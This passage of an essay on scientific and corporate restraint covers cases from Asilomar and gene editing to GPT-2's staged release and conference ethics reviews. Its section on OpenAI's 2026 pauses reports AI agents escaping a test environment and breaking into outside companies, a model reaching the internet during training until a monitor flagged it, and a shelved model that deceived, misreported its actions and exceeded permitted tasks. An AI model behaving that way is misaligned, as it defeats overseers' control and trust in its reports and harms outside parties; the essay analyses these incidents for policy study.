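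The scientists also had unusually favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the work, and no industry yet existed to defend it. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and the patent eventually earned $250 million, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from a biotechnology company. Berg later thought a similar conference would be less successful today. His colleagues had settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form, whereas newer technologies are often "entwined with economic self-interest", as AI clearly is.

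Scientists and governments have spent longer restraining human germline editing, which makes changes to DNA that a person's descendants inherit. More than 70 countries prohibit it, but in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He claimed that the edits would reduce the children's risk of HIV infection, but they may have increased the risk of other diseases (Warmbrod 2023, in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*). Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

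The case fits the unilateralist's curse, because many scientists could have edited an embryo and one did. But it also shows that restraint helped keep the technology from spreading after one person had used it. Nobody else announced such a birth in the next several years, although the method had become fairly cheap. Law, professional disgrace and doctors' reluctance to experiment on children all worked against it. There was also little money in it at first, but that may be changing, since by 2025 start-ups in the United States had raised funds for research on editing embryos.

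Limits on "gain-of-function" research, a loose term for work that may make a virus more dangerous or more easily spread, were enforced mainly through funding. Influenza researchers began a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with other funding to pause too. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects. By early 2019 two influenza projects had approval to resume. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

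The funding pause stopped willing researchers for much longer than their own pause had, but it did not bind private funders or other countries. It also did not settle the dispute over the research. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) describes supporters who thought the work helped scientists develop vaccines and watch for new outbreaks, and opponents who doubted both benefits. Warmbrod adds that the people involved don't share a clear definition of "gain of function". Virologists thus faced much the same problem McCarthy had raised when he asked Weizenbaum how a graduate student could avoid research that nobody had defined.

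The newest case is mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on colleagues not to create it, because they feared that people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. They thought it was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support its creation unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal after studying the risks.

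Adamala abandoned an interesting goal because of its consequences, and critics of the do-ability norm say that evidence of scientists doing this is missing. The call also came before companies had products to sell, which was one of the conditions that Berg thought had helped at Asilomar. But the call relies mainly on scientists' and funders' judgment, and two years is too short to tell whether it has worked, since nobody would have had a mirror organism by now anyway. It will face a harder test if the work becomes easy enough for a small laboratory that disagrees with the call.

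### What collections of cases can show

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected other examples after noticing that people worried about AI often dismissed the idea of slowing it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that not building a dangerous machine was an obvious option that deserved at least some consideration. Matuschak's notes on the piece list some of her examples of valuable technologies that people have developed or adopted more slowly for safety, including nuclear energy, medical research, reproductive technology and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has similarly collected examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including weapons that many at the time had considered inevitable.

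These collections refute the claim that people always build what they can. They can't show how often restraint works, because Grace and Maas went looking for cases of it. Estimating a success rate would require listing all the technologies that once looked feasible, valuable and dangerous, and counting how many were built. The lists may also leave out successes, since a scientist who quietly drops an idea seldom leaves a record, and Rotblat's silence is famous partly because he broke it.

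It is also hard to tell why people held back. Nuclear power stations are expensive as well as frightening, and a weapon that alters the weather might never have been much use to an army. Many of Grace's examples involve slower progress rather than abandonment. Drug regulators delay new medicines, but companies still develop them. Such delays are still relevant to AI, because a few extra years could be valuable if people used them to prepare.

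Restraint seems easier when people normally do without a technology. In a case study published with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh note that countries can simply not use geoengineering, whereas people have strong incentives to develop technologies that offer short-term benefits and commercial rewards. Most parents can have healthy children without editing embryos, and nobody depends on mirror life. But many businesses already depend on AI and want better versions.

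### Withheld faces and voices

AI companies have mostly held back by not releasing systems they have already built. This is much weaker than not building them, because someone can still steal the model, and the company can still use it privately or release it later. Even announcing that a system works can encourage rivals to build their own. Hagendorff uses Bostrom's term "idea hazard" for cases where hearing of an idea is enough to inspire people with bad intentions.

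Withholding a system works better than withdrawing it after release. Hagendorff describes researchers who built a poker program that beat professional players and published only an outline of the code, because the complete program might have harmed online poker. The developers of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, stopped selling it soon after its release, but people could still use it through other websites.

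In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said the company had built face recognition technology and withheld it, though no law required it to. By about 2017 a start-up that became Clearview AI was gathering photographs from the web without permission, and it later sold police a search engine for faces. Google's decision may have helped to delay such a tool by about six years. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because face recognition was much less accurate in 2011.

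In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon banned police from using its software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law regulated it. Police could still buy it from Clearview and other specialist companies. In 2021 Facebook's owner, Meta, shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. In 2024 it began testing facial recognition again, this time to catch fraudulent adverts that used celebrities' faces.

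These companies gave up some business, so their restraint was real. But they were only a few of the many suppliers in the market, and the replaceability argument fits what happened fairly well. A law that bound every supplier, or every police force, would have achieved more.

OpenAI had even less chance to make a difference by holding back voice cloning. In late 2022 it developed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It announced the system in March 2024 but let only a small group of partners use it, citing the risk of misuse, and a year later it still had not released it widely. Another company, ElevenLabs, had already released a voice cloning tool to the public in January 2023. In January 2024, an automated phone call with a fake of President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary election. OpenAI avoided contributing to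 such harm and used its announcement to urge banks to stop relying on voices to identify customers, but it could not keep voice cloning from criminals.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In 2026 OpenAI briefly stopped building its most capable models and decided not to release one it had finished.

OpenAI's first pause in training followed the July incident in which its agents broke into outside companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reported a two-week pause in this kind of training for models meant for release.

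On September 20 another research model, which was supposed to be offline, got onto the internet during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most powerful models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

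OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, during the pause the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

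The replaceability argument doesn't apply to an accident of this kind. If OpenAI's model is about to escape through a flaw in OpenAI's network, no rival will cause the same accident if OpenAI pauses. A pause can therefore be useful even if every competitor keeps working, as long as the danger comes from the developer's own systems. It does much less to reduce dangers from AI in general becoming more capable, because the developer soon goes back to making more capable models.

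On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first.

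No regulator forced the decision. According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI continued some releases. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reported that OpenAI upgraded Sol, a cheaper model, to version 6.1 at its developer conference that autumn.

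OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. The shelved version was due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company was competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. So a company can hold back a finished product for safety reasons even when it has a strong rival and a lot of money at stake.

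But a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Business customers would probably have complained, so OpenAI's caution partly served its commercial interests. Shelving a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people would be a harder test of a company's restraint. After giving up this version, OpenAI also spent the following weeks building a better one. That may have protected users from a particular set of faults, but it did little to slow the growth of AI's abilities.

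To hold back for longer, companies would need their rivals to do the same. In a policy statement that September, OpenAI said it would argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. The same month, Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and meant to stay ahead. If the lead is that large, the United States has less reason than anyone else to fear that a short delay would let someone else build the technology first.

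## Whether consequences can be judged before building

Researchers can hold back a dangerous project only if someone recognises the danger in time. Many AI researchers doubt that anyone can. A new way of training neural networks might be used in a cancer scanner or a weapon, and its inventor may be unable to predict which. If that is usually true, a norm of asking "should we?" before building would add paperwork but do little to improve safety.

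### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions have by then adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and some have an interest in keeping it.

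Collingridge concluded from the dilemma that decision-makers should admit that they can't foresee everything and prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply. He called decisions that allow this "corrigible". He also wanted society to keep several technical options open so that it didn't depend on any one of them. People often cite the dilemma as if it made early judgement hopeless, but he didn't draw that conclusion.

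Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 2 units a year for ten years, and there is a 10% chance that it also does harm worth 30 units a year. Nobody can tell in advance whether it will. If the developer runs the system on its own computers, it can switch it off after one bad year, and the expected value is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (2 − 30) = 15.2.

If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, and the expected value is

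0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (20 − 300) = −10.

The same forecast supports a release that the developer could undo, but not a permanent one. The developer needs to know only that serious harm is possible and whether the release can be undone.

Collingridge also listed features that make a technology hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. People can check for these features before they know anything about the technology's effects. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. The largest AI models have most of these features, since companies train them in enormous data centres and commit money to chips years ahead.

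Collingridge described a trap in energy planning that may also apply to AI. Planners who feared a shortage built generously for expected demand, consumers used more because supply was plentiful, and the forecast seemed to have been right. Similarly, a company that buys chips to meet expected demand has a strong reason to create that demand. Collingridge also thought competition made correction harder, because rivals come to compete over the best version of one technology instead of exploring alternatives.

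His approach still requires foresight, because some harms happen before anyone can reverse the decision. Switching off a model doesn't get rid of a virus it helped someone make, or undo an accident that happened during training, before the developer had decided whether to release the model.

### Responsible research and innovation

The main method scholars have proposed for dealing with the dilemma is responsible research and innovation, in which researchers and funders think about a technology's effects and purposes while it is still taking shape. A framework that Stilgoe and colleagues published in 2013 divides this method into four parts: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

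The student who wanted to recognise people by their walk could have used all four. Anticipation means exploring possible effects without claiming to predict them, so the student might have looked up who bought earlier programs of this kind. Reflexivity means examining one's own aims and assumptions. The student might have noticed that they chose the problem mainly because somebody had already published the data. Inclusion means hearing from people outside the project, such as patients with walking disorders and people who attend protests. Responsiveness means changing the project as a result. The student might have decided to track changes in one consenting patient's walk, which doesn't require a program that can pick strangers out of a crowd.

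Without responsiveness, the other three parts produce a thoughtful document but leave the research program unchanged. Responsiveness bears most directly on the do-ability norm because it gives researchers a reason to change what they build even when it works.

Some research funders have adopted the idea. Stilgoe and Guston describe in *Responsible research and innovation* how it spread through the European Union's research programme and how Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version with the steps anticipate, reflect, engage and act. European policymakers wanted to avoid expensive surprises like the public's rejection of genetically modified crops. In the Netherlands, privacy concerns that officials recognised too late helped to stop the introduction of smart energy meters.

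People could have foreseen that households might object to the meters, which recorded when someone was at home. Officials could have asked households about this without forecasting how the technology would develop. But many of the worries about AI concern abilities that a system doesn't have yet, and consulting the public can't establish whether it will acquire them.

Genus and Stirling object instead that responsible innovation, as institutions practise it, often spends more effort on how to carry out a chosen line of research than on which line to choose. They also think it neglects the question of who can hold researchers and companies accountable for their choices. Their criticism resembles the charge, which Stilgoe and Guston also recount, that the Asilomar conference dealt only with safety.

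Even a well-designed process depends on who supplies the knowledge. Collingridge worried about fields dominated by a few experts, and Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. The safe exposure limit based on his findings turned out to be wrong. In AI, many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them, so an assessment that relies on their advice could have the same weakness.

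### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI wrote down its fears about a language model, GPT-2, before other people could use it, which makes the case an unusually good test of foresight. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, but it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water, and only about half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable.

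OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four ways people might misuse language models: to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI added that there might be other uses it couldn't yet anticipate. It therefore released a much smaller model and withheld the full one, along with the training data and training code.

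OpenAI made this judgement after it had built GPT-2. In its announcement, it did not discuss whether it should have built the model, but said the underlying methods were so central to AI that nobody could control such research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". GPT-2 therefore tests whether people can foresee consequences before release, but gives no example of anyone using that foresight to decide what to build.

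The company then released the model in stages, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI spread the release over nine months so that it could study each size before publishing the next and everyone else would have time to adapt.

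OpenAI and its partners used the time to check whether the fears were realistic. In one study, researchers at Cornell University showed people articles written with GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. When the Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since the public already had one that was nearly as convincing.

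A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This confirmed that extremists could misuse the model.

GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a website used it to check a million articles, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector also correctly identified 95% of the human-written ones. It would catch 9,500 GPT-2 articles but wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged articles. In its six-month update, OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

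To find out whether anyone was misusing the model, OpenAI's staff watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They sorted possible attackers into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that governments and sophisticated criminals could have been using the model unseen.

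Misuse may have been rare because the model was less dangerous than feared, or because OpenAI kept back the better versions for most of the period. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI did not release the full model in February, so we can't tell how much misuse the delay prevented.

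OpenAI's restraint influenced some other developers, as Hagendorff would expect. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington released their own model, GROVER, in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some models private. A student in Munich who had copied GPT-2 decided not to publish the copy after talking to other researchers. Another group published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. The delay was therefore real, but it probably would not have lasted much longer.

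The best defence of GPT-2's staged release came from Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, someone had to create them. A leak can also undermine a staged release, though this did not happen with GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers before publishing the model itself. Someone leaked the model 12 days after the first stage began.

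### What people did with later models

The predictions of 2019 look partly right given what people did with GPT-2's successors. From June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online service, which let the company see how customers used it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model. Their purposes were much more varied than the political disinformation OpenAI had prepared for, and included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

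As a precaution, OpenAI limited the length of its model's answers because it mistakenly expected propagandists to generate long articles, based on earlier influence campaigns that had used articles written by people. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts spreading misleading material might be the greater danger.

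Propagandists did eventually use OpenAI's models. In 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described Russian campaigns that used them to write short political comments, translate and edit articles, and turn news stories into Facebook posts. One campaign also used a model to debug a program that posted on Telegram. The next year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reported that a Chinese actor had used ChatGPT to write long Spanish articles attacking the United States, and that mainstream news outlets in Latin America had published them. OpenAI had not seen a Chinese group do this in the region before, though it had warned about misleading news articles six years earlier.

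OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 the company was also finding task scams and deceptive employment schemes. So at least three of the four fears came true in some form, and fake job applicants are close to the fourth, impersonation. The company was right about the kinds of misuse, but it expected the one that worried it most several years too early and in the wrong format.

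The 2019 list also missed anything like what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies, with no malicious user involved. In an October 2025 edition of the same series, OpenAI had reported finding no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. That report covered the cases OpenAI had caught and was not a forecast, but a reader who used it to judge the next year's dangers would have been badly misled.

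These records are biased. OpenAI could watch people use GPT-3 and ChatGPT on its own service, but it couldn't watch what they did with downloaded copies of GPT-2. The company also chose which cases to publish. The comparison is still good enough to reject the claim that foresight is impossible, since a few researchers with a new model wrote a mostly accurate list in a single blog post. It gives much less support for stopping the project in 2018 because of such a list, since the list had no dates, probabilities or estimates of how much harm each misuse would do.

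### Forecasts of AI progress

Judging a research project's consequences usually involves forecasting how capable AI will become. Forecasters have left a clearer record because they gave numbers and dates.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. Todd's own forecasts were better than most, but those he published in March 2025 for the end of 2026 also assumed too little progress.

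Other evidence suggests that forecasters can be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked people to predict scores on several benchmarks. The median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, which tests computer hacking skills. The median forecast was 62%, and the best model reached 82%. Cybench is only one benchmark, but hacking ability matters a great deal for misuse.

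The State of AI Report, an annual review that publicly grades its own predictions, made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025. It graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The forecasts are meant to cover notable events that might well not happen, so a score of about half is respectable, but a research panel could not comfortably rely on forecasts with that record to approve or refuse projects.

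If reviewers share the errors that Todd found, they will tend to think dangerous abilities are further off than they are. A panel judging in 2026 what a project's method could do by 2028 should then assume it could do more than seems natural. But progress was unusually fast in the period Todd studied, so a panel that corrects too much for these errors could overestimate progress over the next two years.

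A reviewer who wants to know when harm will occur also has to estimate both when a model will acquire an ability and how long people will then take to misuse it. People seem to get these estimates wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI expected misuse of GPT-2 to come sooner than it did, while most of the forecasters Todd scored expected abilities to come later than they did. These errors are compatible because a model may acquire an ability long before criminals or governments find a use for it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

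### Statements and checklists at conferences

In March 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers in computing require every paper and grant proposal to consider all reasonable effects on society, good and bad. Their post for the Association for Computing Machinery's Future of Computing Academy, *It's Time to Do Something*, argued that computing researchers routinely described the benefits of their work and left out the harms. Reviewers could reject a paper that failed to disclose its effects, but they would not reject one because its effects were bad.

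NeurIPS tried a version of this in 2020, when it required authors to add a broader impact statement. The statement did not count towards the page limit, so lack of space was no reason to omit it. Authors who thought the requirement didn't apply to their work could say so, and the organisers told them that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

The requirement changed what papers contained. Hardly any of the influential earlier papers examined by Birhane and colleagues mentioned harm. In 2020 the conference accepted about 1,900 papers, and nearly every team had to write at least a few sentences about consequences or explain why it had none to discuss.

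For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 broader impact statements. Authors wrote about privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, but differed greatly in how specific they were and whom they expected to deal with the problems. A sample of that size is large enough to reveal most of what authors had in mind. If only 1% of all statements mentioned a particular danger, the chance that at least one would appear among 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

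Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the accepted papers and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. They concluded that a conference needs to give authors better incentives and clearer guidance, and to be more open about how it uses the statements. The point about incentives matters most here, because two bland sentences met the requirement, and an author who described a serious danger gained nothing and gave reviewers something to worry about.

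Researchers are wary of admitting even a study's limitations, such as a method that might fail on other data, so admitting that their program could help a secret police force must be harder. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, worked with 30 researchers on exercises for recognising such limitations. They found a perceived stigma around disclosing them and a fear that disclosure would lead to rejection.

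In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors had to say whether they had discussed any possible negative effects on society, and they also answered questions about limitations, data and reproducibility. They could answer "no" and explain why. The change made the task easier for theorists with nothing useful to say about social effects, but it also let any author tick a box in seconds instead of writing a short statement.

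The conference later made the checklist compulsory and rejected papers submitted without it. The 2025 version asked about positive and negative effects on society, and separately about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. Its guidance told authors to point out any direct path to harm, but someone with a general method for training neural networks, for example, did not need to mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster. This exemption is sensible, since otherwise every such paper would contain the same warning, but it covers much of the research that makes AI more capable in general, which is what worries many people concerned about advanced AI.

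ICML, another leading conference, made impact statements compulsory after NeurIPS had dropped them. For papers with no special concerns, its 2024 instructions offered a standard text stating that there were many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors can paste in this text without considering any of those consequences.

### Review before the money arrives

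Stanford University tried a stronger incentive by requiring researchers to discuss possible harms before they could receive their grants. Its Ethics and Society Review covers the wider effects that ordinary university ethics boards leave out.

In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) described a review that researchers must complete before their university releases grant money. Applicants add a short statement to their proposal about the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and how they will reduce those risks. The funding programme judges the proposals on their merits as usual and passes its chosen ones to the review. A panel of professors from fields including the humanities, social sciences, engineering and medicine reads each statement and can accept it or ask for changes, sometimes over several rounds.

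In its first year, the panel worked with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people a project would affect, misuse by others, and datasets that left some groups out. Researchers responded by committing to precautions in their project designs.

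Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 (58%) said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all 26 were willing to go through it again. With so few answers, the true share who would report an influence could be from 37% to 77%. Even 37% would be impressive given the interviews by Do and colleagues, in which no researcher had considered unintended effects without an outside prompt.

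All this evidence comes from researchers' own accounts, given to the people who had designed the review process that controlled their funding. "Influenced" could mean that a team dropped a dangerous feature or that it added a paragraph on fairness. There was no comparison group of similar projects without review, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The researchers also worked at a university that had chosen to try the idea, on grants from an institute publicly committed to human-centred AI.

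The panel mostly helped researchers improve projects that the funders already wanted to support. Someone who applied to build a walking-recognition program might have learned to test it on a wider range of people, which would make surveillance fairer and more accurate. Genus and Stirling found the same weakness in responsible innovation generally. A panel could overcome it by asking whether a project should exist, but it would need the authority to reject projects, and researchers might be less candid with a panel that used that authority.

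### Why the timing of review matters

Conferences review papers after the research is done. Reviewers can ask for a warning or refuse to publish, but they can't recover the time the team spent, and they have no practical way to make people forget a method that works.

A grant panel can do much more about a concern than someone who raises it after the work is done. The team can still choose another problem without wasting anything, or build a version that is less useful to an attacker. Smith and colleagues distinguish between "reflection on action", which comes afterwards, and "reflection in action", when researchers adjust their work as they go. They designed their exercises for use afterwards because they thought the culture of machine learning wasn't ready for more, but they hoped the exercises would lead to reflection in action.

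Publication review could still affect earlier choices if researchers expected it to be strict. A student who knew that NeurIPS would reject surveillance tools might not start building one. But NeurIPS promised in 2020 not to reject papers over their statements, and later accepted a "no" with an explanation, so researchers have had little reason to change their plans.

Early review faces the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, because the panel has to decide when it knows least. In 2018 nobody could have said how convincing GPT-2's articles would be. A panel that met after the 124-million-parameter model was ready could have tested it and made a reasonable guess about the next larger model. Reviewing a project more than once would combine some of the advantages of early and late review. A funder could pay for a small version first and release more money only after the team had measured what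 that version could do, much as OpenAI used its smaller models to inform decisions about releasing the larger ones.

This would suit AI better than many sciences, because the expensive step, training a large model, starts at a definite moment and often follows cheaper trials. Some company safety frameworks already tie decisions to tests of this kind. But academic grants fund very little of the most capable AI, so even a good university panel would rarely see the projects that worry people most.

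### How to find out whether review changes what researchers start

To find out whether ethics review affects which projects go ahead, a funder could randomly choose which applicants must go through review, tell them before they write their proposals, and then follow every project, including those it turned down. The funder would learn more this way than from a survey of satisfied grant-holders, which can't settle the question.

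Telling applicants about the review early matters because the panel might not see its largest effect. If people who expect a review stop proposing dangerous projects, the panel will see only harmless ones and will seem to have nothing to do. Outside experts could rate the dangers of reviewed and unreviewed proposals without knowing which group each came from. A lower share of risky proposals in the reviewed group would reveal the effect.

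The study would have to be large. If 5% of proposals were seriously risky, Stanford's first 41 would have contained about two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%, a funder would need about 900 proposals in each group. A national research council could manage that over a few years, but a single university probably couldn't.

The funder would also have to find out what happened to the abandoned ideas. A researcher who drops a project because of the review may take it to a company, or another laboratory may do the same work a few months later. In either case, the review changed who started the project but had little effect on whether anyone did. If most abandoned ideas stayed abandoned for several years, the replaceability argument would be wrong for at least that kind of research.

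Finally, panels could treat their warnings as forecasts. For each project, members would write down the harms they expected, with a probability and a date, and someone would later check which ones had occurred. A panel that assigned a 10% chance to each of 200 possible harms should see about 20 of them occur. If none did, the panel would be stopping or altering good projects needlessly, and if 60 did, it would be letting through three times as many harms as it expected. OpenAI's 2019 list would have been much more useful with probabilities, because other researchers could then have worked out how far to trust the next list.

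## Proposals to change what laboratories and funders reward

Conference and grant reviews mostly adjust projects that researchers have already chosen. Other proposals are meant to influence which projects researchers choose. They range from having researchers answer questions about their own work and then do as they like, to forbidding anyone to build a system until they have convinced other people that it is safe.

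### Self-assessment

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) contains a 15-question form on how a piece of research affects existential risk, meaning danger that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Eight questions are about making future AI systems safer, such as which hazards the work reduces and whether the results are fragile. Six are about the balance between safety and general capabilities. Researchers have to explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities and name a way it could bring the danger closer. They can use the last question to note any doubts.

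Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for a well-known paper on adversarial training. Tiny changes to an image can make a program misidentify it. In adversarial training, an automatic attacker looks for the worst such changes while the program learns to withstand them. Hendrycks and Mazeika connected this to existential risk by arguing that a powerful AI given a flawed measure of what people want would search for the flaws, much as an attacker does. A measure that resists attack would be harder to exploit. They admitted that the image changes in the paper might be irrelevant to that problem. On capabilities, they noted that the method makes programs less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train, but acknowledged that other researchers had used it to improve language models.

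One of their answers shows that researchers can choose a protective project, assess it honestly and still see companies ignore the result. Question 8 is whether an approach trades off against general abilities or economic value, and they ticked the box. Most image classifiers in use did without adversarial training because of its drawbacks. According to their own guidance, a tick is evidence that a method isn't viable unless firm regulations require it.

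The form takes a researcher perhaps a few hours. The benefit could far outweigh that time if people filled it in before starting, since Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate from military aviation that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. It is also encouraging that the computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed usually thought about consequences when a form required it. But Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples all cover finished papers, and the two researchers report no test of whether the form changes what people start. The examples do suggest that authors will admit small side effects. In the form for their own work on moral behaviour in text-based games, Hendrycks and Mazeika said they had made a widely used software library faster, which also helps capabilities research.

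The main objection to Hendrycks and Mazeika's form is that they designed it for safety papers, so a group training a larger model for a sponsor has no reason to fill it in. Even if the group did, no answer would oblige it to stop. A funder could attach consequences to the answers, but applicants would then have the same reason to play down dangers that authors at NeurIPS had.

### Paying for protection first

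Under differential technology development, funders speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out the principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies protect people against it, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For a program that designs proteins, these might be a filter that blocks toxins, a faster way to make vaccines, and a program that can design only one family of medicines.

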